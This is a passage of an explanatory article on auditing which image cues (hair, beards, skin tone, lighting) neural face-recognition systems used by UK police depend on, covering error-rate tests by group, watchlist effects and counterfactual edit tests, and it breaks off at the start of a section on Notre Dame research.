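# How humans can audit which cues neural surveillance models use for decisions

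## What does it mean for a surveillance network to use a cue?

Police forces, border agencies and companies use neural networks to match faces in camera images, follow people from one camera to the next, or flag behaviour. A neural network is a program whose output depends on millions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the program on examples instead of writing rules by hand. A cue is any property of an image or video that could influence the output, such as eye shape, skin tone, a beard, a coat, the light or the wall behind the person. Auditing cues means finding out which of them the output depends on. Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, listed this among their field's open problems. They asked which parts of an image and which features decide a match, and treated this separately from whether a system makes more errors for some groups.

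One-to-one verification, the simplest face system, compares a face with a single reference, as when an airport checkpoint compares a traveller with their passport photograph. The other uses are searches, and the UK Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2025) describes the two that police rely on most. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, a set of reference images of people the police want to find. Retrospective facial recognition compares a stored image, typically from CCTV or a phone, with a database of custody photographs.

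Some systems do not need a face. Person re-identification links images of the same body across cameras, and gait recognition identifies people by how they walk. Behaviour detection looks for actions. The Home Office gives the example of software that alerts a police station when somebody repeatedly paces the area at a known suicide hotspot. The Home Office also describes a search through hundreds of hours of high-street footage for a jacket of a certain colour and style. Most of the difficulty of auditing face recognition arises because nobody specifies the cue, as an operator does in the jacket search.

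### From a face to a match

*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) divides the work of a face recognition system into enrolment, when the operator turns reference photographs into stored templates, and recognition, when the system makes a template from a new image and compares it with the stored ones. The system uses the same steps to turn an image into a template in both cases.

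Software first detects the face by finding the part of the picture that contains it. It then aligns the face by locating the eyes, nose and mouth, and shifting and scaling the picture so that these landmarks always fall in the same places. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses five facial points to fix a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, and many later systems do the same. An auditor can therefore rule out a coat or a shop front outside the crop as an influence on the score, unless it affected the detection or the alignment.

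The network turns this crop, which holds 37,632 colour values, into a list of numbers called a template or embedding. In the ArcFace recipe the list has 512 numbers, and none of them has a label such as "width of nose". Kim and colleagues write that face networks "amalgamate all visible cues" into the template, including scars, expression and age, and that this makes it hard to tell which attributes contributed to a match.

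To compare two templates a and b, the system computes their cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the template, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Most systems rescale every template to length 1, so the division is unnecessary and the similarity is the sum of the products. It equals 1 when two templates point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) measured average distances between templates on a standard collection of web photographs. For one ArcFace network, these distances correspond to similarities of about 0.71 between two pictures of the same person and almost exactly 0 between pictures of two strangers.

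The system reports a match when a similarity score exceeds a threshold that someone has set. Vendors use their own scales, so a threshold is uninformative without the name of the system. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives a threshold of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, for some live police systems. The *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, used 55 as its main setting. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) gave 3500 as a suitable value.

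People then review the result. According to the British government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a trained operator visually compares the candidates from a retrospective search and passes a confirmed match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again. After a live alert, an officer on the street decides what to do. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that about 353,000 attempted matches produced 173 alerts, officers intervened on 143 of them, and 57 arrests followed. The College of Policing's *Terminology*, part of its guidance to forces, treats the accuracy of live recognition in use as depending on both the technology and the human decision.

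How much human review adds depends partly on what the reviewers look at. In the experiment behind *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), participants often hesitated when one picture of a suspect showed braids and another a buzz cut, and their comments suggested that many began by matching hairstyles. These comments were informal, and the researchers did not set out to measure them. Still, if a network and its reviewer both rely on hair, the reviewer's agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

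### Counting the errors

A comparison is mated when both images show the same person and non-mated when they show different people. A search is mated when its subject is on the watchlist and non-mated otherwise. This distinction gives four error measures, two for one-to-one comparisons and two for searches.

| Measure | Counted over | Share in which |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | non-mated comparisons | the score exceeds the threshold |
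| False non-match rate (FNMR) | mated comparisons | the score falls short of the threshold |
| True positive identification rate (TPIR) | mated searches | the system returns the right person |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | non-mated searches | the system returns anyone at all |

The College of Policing calls the last of these the false alert rate and divides by everyone who walks past the camera, whether or not they are on the watchlist. Very few passers-by are on a watchlist, so the two figures barely differ.

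Raising the threshold lowers both search rates. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Corsight system, raising it from 45 to 60 cut the FPIR from 1.20% to 0.05% and the TPIR from 93.8% to 86.7%. A larger watchlist raises the FPIR, because searching N images involves N comparisons, each with its own small chance of a false match. While the rates stay small, the FPIR is roughly N times the FMR. At threshold 55, the laboratory observed an FPIR of 0.17% with 180,000 images, or about one false match per 100 million comparisons. With 1,800 images, it expected one false alert for every 57,000 non-mated passers-by.

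An auditor can compute all four rates without knowing which cues the network uses. The rates depend on who was in the images and whether the system was correct, so a network that matched people by their ears could have the same rates as one that matched them by their eyebrows.

### Why nobody chose the cues

No one chooses the network's cues during training. Deng and colleagues trained their largest networks on 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. Each person has a reference direction in the space of templates. Training adjusts the weights so that every image's template makes a small angle with its own person's direction and large angles with all the others, and it requires an extra margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to keep people well apart. Humans supply the identity label attached to each picture, though in the largest collections even that label often comes from automatic clustering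 of web images, as Kim and colleagues point out. The objective contains no term for eyes, skin or hair. Any feature that helps separate the 85,000 people lowers the training error, including hairstyle if someone wears the same one in most of their photographs.

Training data alone cannot show which cue a network uses. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. The developers meant it to classify them by shape, but a shortcut rule fitted the training pictures just as well. The network did well on pictures similar to the training set and failed on different ones.

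*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested which cue a network uses when several predict the label equally well. In the training set of faces, ethnicity, gender and age band all changed together between two classes, so a network could score perfectly using any one of them. The researchers then showed the trained networks faces that combined the cues in new ways and checked which cue the answers followed. Three kinds of network, each trained ten times from different random starting weights, relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. On coloured shapes, nearly every answer followed colour. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that cues with a short description correspond to far more settings of the weights, so training is more likely to find one of those settings.

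Their networks sorted small pictures into two classes, which is easier than telling thousands of people apart, so the ranking may not carry over to a police system. The more general finding is that the networks developed a ranking at all, since no one trained them to. Real face matchers show a similar effect. Leroy and colleagues found that templates of men and women fall into clearly separate regions, although the matchers were not trained to separate them, and they call the separation emergent.

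### Recorded and used: a small example

Take templates of three numbers instead of 512. Two strangers have the templates (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) and (0.48, −0.6, 0.64), both of length 1. Suppose the third number tracks hairstyle, high for people who wear long braids and near zero for others. The similarity is

0.6 × 0.48 + 0.48 × (−0.6) + 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.288 − 0.288 + 0.4096 ≈ 0.41

At a threshold of 0.40, the system reports a match between two different people. The first two products cancel, so the whole score comes from the third. Without the third number, the similarity is 0, the usual value for strangers.

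A network uses a cue if changing that cue and nothing else changes the score or the decision. By this definition, the network uses hairstyle here. A cue can also change the score without changing the decision. If the threshold had been 0.50, the score would still have dropped from 0.41 to 0 without the hairstyle number, but the system would have reported no match either way.

The example is simpler than any real network. A real cue usually spreads over many of the 512 numbers, and each number responds to several cues, so there is seldom one entry to delete. A counterfactual test, which compares outputs before and after a change to one cue, is sounder. Here, that means changing the hair in the photograph, leaving the face alone and running the whole pipeline again. Hair is a plausible cue for a real network to use. *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026) trained face networks with attribute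 labels alongside identities and found that recognition was strongly sensitive to suppressing the hair attributes. Models given only the attribute labels, without pictures, could also predict identity to a notable degree, so part of the attributes' value may come from the habits of the people in the dataset. Ordinary face networks are not trained with these extra labels, so the result does not establish how much a given police system depends on hair.

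Hairstyle matters legally as well as technically because it can act as a proxy for a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity, which means it varies with that attribute without being protected itself. If 80% of the women in a town and 20% of the men wear braids, two women picked at random will both wear them 64% of the time, and two men 4% of the time. If the network falsely matches only pairs who both wear braids, and does so equally often for either sex, its false match rate will be sixteen times as high for pairs of women as for pairs of men.

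### Three claims that sound alike

Critics and defenders of surveillance systems argue over three claims that are easy to confuse, although each can be true without the others. The claims are that a system makes more errors for one group, that its network records an attribute, and that its decision depends on that attribute.

The error gap in the imaginary town came from a cue, but gaps can have other causes. The National Physical Laboratory notes that the demographic make-up of a watchlist can by itself change how false positives are distributed across groups, so a force could widen or narrow a gap by changing the list without changing the network. Poor light at one camera could also affect the gap if one group passed it more often. A measured gap is therefore a reason to look for a cue, but it doesn't identify one. Equal error rates don't rule out a cue either. If men and women in the town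 wore braids equally often, braids would still cause false matches, in equal numbers for each group.

An attribute is recorded when someone can predict it from the network's internal numbers. The usual tool is an attribute classifier, a small model trained to predict an attribute such as age or sex from templates. Networks commonly record attributes, and not only from faces. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) reports that a linear classifier could predict both gender and camera angle from the templates of networks that identify people by their bodies. But a decision doesn't have to use everything in a template. Suppose the system in the example deleted the third number just before comparing templates. The two strangers would score 0, but anyone with the stored templates could still tell who wears braids, which is a privacy problem.

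A surveillance network uses a cue if its output depends on that cue. To test this, somebody has to change the cue and see whether the output changes. A correlation between an attribute and the scores is not enough, because people who differ in one respect tend to differ in others, and their photographs also differ in lighting and pose.

What an auditor can establish also depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. That is enough to measure error rates, if the auditor has images of known people, and to edit a photograph and compare the results. But if the system shows alerts and hides scores, the auditor can't see score changes that don't cross the alert threshold, such as the fall from 0.41 to 0 in the example with a threshold of 0.50. White-box access adds the network's weights and internal values. Striking out the third number and training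 an attribute classifier both require white-box access, or at least a copy of the templates.

### Who needs which answer

In January 2026 British police wrongfully arrested an Asian man in a case that, according to POST, involved retrospective facial recognition. To find out whether the system would still have put him forward if his hair, his beard or the camera angle had been different, someone in his position would need a test on the same photograph and database image, at the same threshold. A table of error rates is little help with that question, though it may show that people of his ethnicity face more false matches and so give him grounds for complaint.

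An officer who receives an alert has perhaps a minute to deal with it and needs to know which resemblances the score already reflects. If the system relies heavily on hair, seeing the same hair on the person in the street adds almost no new evidence, so the officer should compare features that contributed less to the score. For this purpose, a rough description of which features the system usually relies on, accurate for most alerts, would be more useful than an exact account of a single case.

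A regulator has to judge the system across everyone who walks past it, using the police force's actual match threshold and watchlist. The regulator needs to know whether decisions depend on a protected attribute or a proxy for one, how strongly, and how many people this affects. The assessment has to be repeated for each new version of the software, because the weights change. Nobody chose the cues the old version used, so there is no guarantee that the new version uses the same ones.

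## What do error rates for different groups reveal?

Official bodies mostly test face recognition by counting its errors separately for different groups. The tester collects images of people whose identity, sex, age and ethnicity are on record, runs them through the system at a fixed threshold, and works out the true and false positive rates for each group. The tester then uses a statistical test to check whether the differences are larger than chance would usually produce. The National Physical Laboratory usually does this testing for British police.

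### The walk-through test

The Metropolitan Police collected the laboratory's test material in the summer of 2022. Over five days, 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets walked past live facial recognition cameras that police were using on the public at Oxford Street, Piccadilly Circus and Cardiff. Each volunteer made about ten passes, and barcode scans logged all 3,988 of them.

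The National Physical Laboratory evaluated Corsight's Apollo 4, the software that Essex Police use, by replaying this video against a watchlist of about 180,000 custody photographs. These "filler" images came in equal numbers from six groups: women and men who described themselves as Asian, Black or white. The laboratory added a photograph of each volunteer to the watchlist to measure the TPIR. It left these photographs out when measuring the FPIR, so any alert on a volunteer was false.

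At threshold 55, the system found volunteers on 89% of passes. The false positive identification rate, scaled to a watchlist of 18,000 images, was 0.017%. The true positive identification rate ranged from 86.5% for white men to 94.3% for Black men, but the variation across the six groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.15, so chance alone would produce differences at least this large in about 15% of such tests). The differences in false alerts were not significant either, and the laboratory called the algorithm equitable at this setting.

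At threshold 50, the group differences in false alerts became significant. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) for Black women, scaled to 18,000 images, was 0.267%. This exceeded the College of Policing's suggested limit of 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, so the laboratory judged the system no longer equitable. With 1,800 images, the rate would be 0.027%, and the same algorithm counted as equitable at the same threshold.

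These verdicts follow from the laboratory's definition, which counts a difference between groups against a system only if it is statistically significant and matters to the people affected. The second condition is reasonable, but the first makes a small test easier to pass than a large one.

### Seven false alerts

At threshold 55, the whole evaluation produced seven false alerts, on three people: an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. The published average rate for the 60 Black women was 0.83%. Only one of them triggered any false alerts, so her own rate was 60 times the average, or about half of her passes. The same calculation gives one false alert for each of the men, so the other five came from the woman.

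Because one person's passes are so alike, it is safer to count people than alerts. False alerts affected 2 of 111 Black volunteers and 0 of 168 white volunteers. If two people were picked at random from these 279, both would be Black about 16% of the time (111/279 × 110/278), so these counts are little evidence of a gap between the groups.

Finding no false alerts among the 168 white volunteers is not evidence of equal error rates either. If a share p of white people would have a false alert over ten passes, the chance of seeing none among 168 is (1 − p)¹⁶⁸. This chance falls to 5% only when p reaches about 1.8%, so the result is compatible with any true rate up to about 1.8%. By coincidence, 1.8% is also the observed share of Black volunteers who had a false alert (2 in 111).

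Results at lower thresholds help interpret the absence of false alerts for white volunteers at threshold 55. At threshold 40, the FPIR was 6.98% for Black volunteers and 0.30% for white volunteers, a 23-fold gap that chance alone would almost never produce (p < 0.001). The laboratory found that the overall FPIR halves with every 3.5-point increase in threshold. If the white volunteers' rate fell at that pace, it would be about 0.015% at threshold 55, or one false alert in 6,500 passes. They made only about 1,700 passes, so zero false alerts was the most likely result even if the 23-fold gap persisted.

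Finding out whether false alert rates differ by race would take a much larger test. Suppose 1.8% of Black people and 0.6% of white people would have a false alert over ten passes. A tester would need about 1,300 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The National Physical Laboratory acknowledges that there were too few alerts at threshold 55 to reveal any variation, so "equitable" is a strong word for that finding.

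Police deployments involve far more passers-by. In Essex Police's *Equality impact assessment* (2026), Detective Superintendent Stephen Jennings reports four false alerts from about 2.59 million faces at threshold 55, with an average watchlist of 2,000 images. The laboratory's rate, scaled to the Essex deployments, predicts about 50 false alerts, or about 14 without the one woman who triggered five. Essex's crowds and watchlists also differ from the laboratory's, and the force can record a false alert only if somebody realises it was false. Still, the laboratory's estimate rests on three people, so it could easily be wrong by this much.

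One of the four Essex errors occurred in August 2025, when the system matched a passer-by to a side-on photograph of a missing child with a score of 75.46, as Jennings reports. None of the false alerts in the laboratory scored above 61. The laboratory used front-facing custody photographs, so its error rates may not apply to the pictures that families hand in.

### A second test of the same vendor's system

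University of Cambridge researchers tested the Essex system in February 2025 by sending 188 actors past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others. Jennings puts the difference between Black and white participants at about 10 people in every 100.

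The laboratory's 89% was at least partly due to easier conditions. Its volunteers walked on bright summer days and were told not to look down at their phones, and the watchlist held portraits taken the same day. Even within that test, the TPIR ranged from 84% on one Oxford Street date to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. This difference was statistically significant and slightly larger than the spread between demographic groups. The rate could plausibly fall much further on a winter street. The two teams may also have tested different versions of the software.

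The two results on ethnicity are closer than the conclusions drawn from them suggest. In the laboratory's test, the system found Black volunteers 3.2 percentage points more often than white volunteers, and given the standard errors, the true difference could be anywhere from −1 to 7 points. Cambridge's 10-point gap is outside that range, but gaps shrink as everyone's rate approaches 100%. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and one group's scores are higher by a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap is then 10 points if the system finds half of all people, but under 5 points if it finds 89%. The same difference in scores could therefore produce both results.

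The choice of statistical test matters too. The laboratory tested all six groups together. Comparing Black men directly with white men, using its published standard errors, gives a gap of 7.8 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 0.2% of the time. Picking the most extreme of the 15 possible pairs exaggerates the evidence, and a standard correction for this raises the probability to about 4%. The laboratory's data therefore contain some evidence of a gap in the same direction as Cambridge's. However, the gap may have nothing to do with faces, because more Black volunteers attended on the Piccadilly Circus date, when the system found the most people.

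False matches were rare in Cambridge's test, and accounts of them differ. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people misidentified were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the sample, and that the researchers thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation. If misidentification were unrelated to race, four or more of the six would be Black about 3.8% of the time. Jennings, however, reports that the study found no disparity in incorrect identification. Six people are too few to establish a disparity with much confidence, but the result doesn't support a flat statement that none exists.

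Essex's ethics committee rightly advised the police not to accept either result on its own and to ask both teams together why their results differed (ecda, *Data Ethics Committee minutes*, 2025). Running the laboratory and Chelmsford recordings through the same version of the software would separate the effect of street conditions from that of the software version.

### Five thresholds, five different gaps

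Retrospective searches gave much clearer results because they produced more errors. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec algorithm that police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The laboratory used still photographs of the same 401 volunteers and ran 3,914 non-mated searches against about 180,000 images. The table gives the FPIR for some groups and, in the last row, the TPIR for everyone.

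| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| TPIR, everyone | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black subjects was about 140 times the rate for white subjects. The ratio fell to ten at 0.75 and about four at 0.70, while the difference between the two rates grew from 5 percentage points at 0.80 to 39 at 0.70. Anyone quoting a single ratio therefore needs to give the threshold too. The 140 figure is also unreliable because the white rate at that threshold, 0.04%, represents false positives in only one or two searches.

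Police seem to use a threshold close to 0.80. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) doesn't give the police threshold, but it reports a true match rate of over 99% there. In the laboratory's test, the algorithm reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month. The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive but revealed a gap in detection rates. The algorithm then found 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of white subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects. Among Black men, it found 83.0%.

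A false match in a retrospective search puts someone in the database at risk of becoming a suspect. Most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the search image, so the risk to each group depends partly on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates and white men 4%. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. It concluded that the mix of search images can affect fairness more than the algorithm does.

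The laboratory's earlier test of a third vendor, NEC, also found more false positives for Black subjects at lower thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The agreement between the three tests is weaker evidence than it looks because they used the same volunteers. A few volunteers who closely resemble people in the custody photographs could raise their group's false positive rate in all three.

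### Why strangers in the same group score higher

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has far larger samples. In its first major study of the subject, published in 2019, NIST found that most of the algorithms it tested performed differently across groups. It now updates its results as vendors submit new software.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes the two kinds of error to different causes. Missed matches depend heavily on photo quality, which suffers when a camera underexposes dark skin or nobody tilts it for a very tall person. False matches occur mainly because two faces are anatomically similar, and can happen even with excellent photographs. NIST therefore measures false matches between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, because random pairs would include many that are easy to tell apart, such as a young woman and an old man.

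Similarity between two people greatly affects how often an algorithm falsely matches them. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother of NIST shows one algorithm's false match rates for men aged 20 to 35 at a single threshold. The algorithm matched two strangers from West Africa about once in 1,550 comparisons, two from Eastern Europe about once in 24,000, and a West African with an Eastern European about once in a million.

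The arrangement of templates explains how this can happen. Leroy and colleagues found that templates of men and women lie in separate regions, so the templates of two women are somewhat similar even if the women share nothing but their sex. Suppose that the average similarity is 0 for strangers from different groups and 0.1 for strangers from the same group, with a standard deviation of 0.08 for both. A threshold of 0.40 is then 5 standard deviations above the first average and 3.75 above the second. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance of exceeding the threshold is about 1 in 3.5 million for the first pair and 1 in 11,000 for the second. The difference of 0.1 is too small to notice in any single score, but it raises the false match rate about 300-fold.

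The shift can also be larger for one group than for another. NIST suggests this may happen when the training images include too few people from a group. A network with little training in telling these people apart may place their templates closer together.

A gap between groups can look trivial when a tester reports it as a difference instead of a ratio. Jennings cites NIST results for an earlier Corsight algorithm, with false match rates of 0.0011 for Black women and 0.0005 for white women, and subtracts one from the other to get a "bias differential" of 0.0006. But the rate for Black women was more than twice the rate for white women. Both rates also come from a threshold too loose for a street camera. About one comparison in 1,000 produced a false match at that threshold, compared with about one in 100 million in the laboratory's test at threshold 55.

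### What the watchlist contributes

Since false matches mostly occur within a group, the people on a watchlist help determine who gets stopped. For a passer-by, the FPIR is roughly the sum, over every group on the list, of the number of images from that group multiplied by the false match rate between that group and the passer-by's own. With Grother's rates and a watchlist of 100 young men, the results are:

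| Watchlist | West African passer-by | Eastern European passer-by |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Eastern Europeans | 0.01% | 0.42% |
| 50 of each | 3.2% | 0.21% |
| 100 West Africans | 6.3% | 0.01% |

The network and threshold are the same in every row. Eastern Europeans have about 40 times as many false alerts as West Africans with the first list, but West Africans have 15 times as many as Eastern Europeans with the second. The laboratory used a balanced list, so its figures correspond to the middle row. A police force with a different mix on its list will have a different gap. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* states that the force does not routinely record the demographics of its watchlists, so nobody can do this calculation for an ordinary deployment.

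The same reasoning helps interpret NIST's search results. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes searches with about 858,000 good-quality photographs against some 728,000 border-crossing images. In one case it highlights, East Asian women had about 200 times the false positive identification rate (FPIR) of Eastern European women. In another, West African women had 19 times the European rate. Elsewhere in the table, the rate was at most three times as high.

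Most of the difference between the 200-fold gap for East Asian women and the 19-fold gap for West African women came from the makeup of the database, but the gaps themselves did not. The database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches come only from a woman's own group, East Asian women had 3.4 times as many chances of a false match as Eastern European women, and West African women had 0.38 times as many. Dividing by these figures changes the gaps to about 60-fold and 50-fold. These estimates are rough because some people had more images than others.

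Watchlist size needs similar care. Dividing the FPIR by ten for a list a tenth as long works only while the rate is small. If every comparison is independent and has the same false match rate, the exact relation is

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

where N is the number of images on the list. For Black women at Cognitec's threshold of 0.70, the FPIR was 71.6% with 180,000 images. Simple division gives 7.2% for 18,000 images, while the formula gives 11.8%. NIST warns that some search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons at all. For those, the tester has to measure the rate at the actual size.

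Scaling also hides how the risk is spread. If one photograph on the list caused all five false alerts for the woman in the Corsight test, cutting the list at random to a tenth of its size would give her a nine in ten chance of triggering no false alerts and a one in ten chance of still triggering one on every second pass. Scaling gives only the average of those outcomes, which is one false alert every twenty passes. Similarly, "one in 57,000 passers-by" is an average over many people with almost no risk and a few who resemble somebody the police want.

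### From a gap to a cue

If a police force's own software, threshold and watchlist produce more false alerts for Black women, Black women bear more of the harm, whatever the cause. Comparing error rates by group shows such a disparity better than any other method, if enough people are tested. It can also rule out simple explanations. At threshold 0.80, the Cognitec algorithm had a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women, so neither dark skin alone nor being female alone can explain the high rate for Black women.

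The error rate for Black women could have many causes. They may have worn similar hairstyles in the custody photographs, the algorithm may separate their facial features poorly, or the photographs may have had similar lighting. Age could also contribute, since the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.1% for people over 41 and 5.2% for people in their twenties. Each of these causes would produce the same error rates, so an auditor can separate them only by changing one cue at a time.

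Equal rates are just as hard to interpret, because two broad groups can have similar totals even when the errors within them follow different patterns. At 0.80, the false positive rates for Asian and Black subjects (4.0% and 5.5%) did not differ significantly. But nearly all the false positives among Black subjects fell on women, while among Asian subjects the rate was, if anything, higher for men (5.3% against 3.0%).

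A group's error rate can change with the threshold even when the network uses the same cues. In the Cognitec test, every group had a false positive rate of zero at a threshold of 0.90, but the rates ranged from zero to 9.9% at 0.80. The network, photographs and similarity scores were the same at both thresholds, so whatever cues raised the scores of Black women at 0.80 raised them just as much at 0.90.

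## What happens to a match when one cue is changed?

A counterfactual test changes one cue in an image and compares the model's outputs. It gives the most direct evidence that an outsider with black-box access can get of whether the model uses that cue. If the two versions of the image differ only in that cue, it must have caused any change in the output. Covering a patch of the face to draw a heatmap is a crude version of this test. An auditor with white-box access can change the template instead of the image.

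Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) tested the effects of poor image quality in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*. They generated 50,000 artificial faces and altered contrast, brightness, motion blur, head pose or resolution, one at a time and by varying amounts. In each of 256 repetitions, an ArcFace network searched for 167 altered faces in a gallery of 167 unaltered ones. Only 83 of the altered faces had their originals in the gallery. Blur and low resolution made the system miss more people. False positives were most common near the original quality and mostly fell as the pictures got worse, probably because degrading a picture also removes chance resemblances between strangers. Low contrast and high brightness were exceptions and could produce many false positives.

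Error rates were consistently higher for women and for Black people. However, the experiment changed only image quality, so this finding simply compares groups of different (artificial) people. The mated searches were also easy because they compared a picture with an altered copy of itself rather than a photograph from another day.

### The steps of a test

The auditor starts by choosing a cue narrow enough to change, such as a full beard rather than "looking masculine". Earlier research can suggest candidates. For example, *Frequency Matters* (2025) lists hairstyle, facial hair and lighting among the causes researchers have proposed for gaps between groups.

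Next, the auditor makes the image pairs. A match involves two faces, and changing one tests something different from changing both. Adding a beard to one of two pictures of the same man tests whether a beard can stop the system from matching them, while adding beards to pictures of two strangers tests whether a shared beard can produce a false match.

Human raters then check that the edit worked and that the rest of the face stayed the same. For *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), researchers used an image editor to turn women into men and men into women, and annotators threw out pictures in which the sex had not changed or something else had. But in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, participants sometimes rejected genuine pictures of a suspect because the hairstyle was different. A rater who makes the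 same mistake might report that an edit changed the person when it changed only the hair.

The last step is to run both versions through the system and compare the scores and the decisions. Suppose an auditor adds beards to both faces in 1,000 pairs of strangers, with these results:

| | Match after | No match after |
|---|---|---|
| Match before | 2 | 1 |
| No match before | 9 | 988 |

Three pairs match before the edit and 11 after it. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the ten pairs whose result changed. If beards made no difference, each of these changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses. Ten of them have exactly nine heads and one has ten heads, so the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

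p = 2 × (10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.02

An auditor who ignored the pairing and treated 3 in 1,000 and 11 in 1,000 as results from separate samples would get a p-value of about 0.06. Pairing helps because each pair serves as its own comparison.

The calculation assumes the pairs are independent, so each face should appear in only one pair. If the same man appeared in all nine new matches, they would amount to little more than one observation, as did the five false alerts on one woman in the Corsight test.

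A low p-value also doesn't prove that the beard was responsible. Editing software can leave faint traces in a picture, and two faces edited by the same software may score higher because of those traces alone. The auditor can check this with a sham edit, which puts both faces through the software but leaves their chins bare. If the sham edit produces as many new matches as adding the beard did, the beard is not the cause.

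### Scores are more sensitive than decisions

A match rate of 3 in 1,000 implies a loose threshold. At the National Physical Laboratory's main setting, the Corsight system made about one false match per 100 million comparisons, so 1,000 pairs of strangers would almost certainly produce no matches before or after the edit. An auditor who can see the similarity scores can still detect an effect. Suppose the beards raise similarity by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.0016, so the average change is more than 12 standard errors above zero even if no pair crosses the threshold.

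*AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.04 between strangers of the same sex and race, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If these scores follow a bell curve, adding even 0.02 to all of them roughly triples the false match rate at a threshold of 0.40.

Leroy and colleagues instead suggest calling a network approximately invariant to a change if the change moves a template by less than a chosen fraction of the average distance between photographs of the same person. This is a sensible way to compare cues, but it is less useful for judging false matches, where a small shift can matter a great deal.

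### Three ways to get the pictures

The most trustworthy way to get pairs is to photograph the same people twice, for example with and without glasses or with the camera at two heights, because the face and the cue are both real. But this is slow, and some cues, such as skin tone, are hard to change on a living person. Other conditions must also stay fixed between the two photographs. In the mask-removal study, 91 faces in a set of US senators had both masked and unmasked photographs, but these were taken at different times and in different settings, so more than the mask had changed.

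An auditor can instead search existing photographs for pairs that differ in the cue and are otherwise as similar as possible. This provides many real faces at little cost. But it controls only for what somebody has thought to measure, and the photographs with the cue usually show different people from those without it.

The third way is to edit real photographs or generate artificial faces. Editing can produce any number of pairs, and it is most convincing when the change is simple and known. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for the Study of the Effects* (2025) compared photographs with copies altered by social media filters. It measured how well a network separated same-person scores from different-person scores using d-prime, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. D-prime was 12.66 for unfiltered photographs and averaged 5.15 for one group of Snapchat filters.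 Filters that warped the shape of the face reduced recognition the most. Filters that covered part of the face also reduced it, while changes of colour tone mattered less.

### Hair, beards and the gap between women and men

Researchers at the University of Notre Dame have spent several years studying why face recognition makes more errors on women. They mostly matched existing photographs from MORPH, a collection of police-style portraits.

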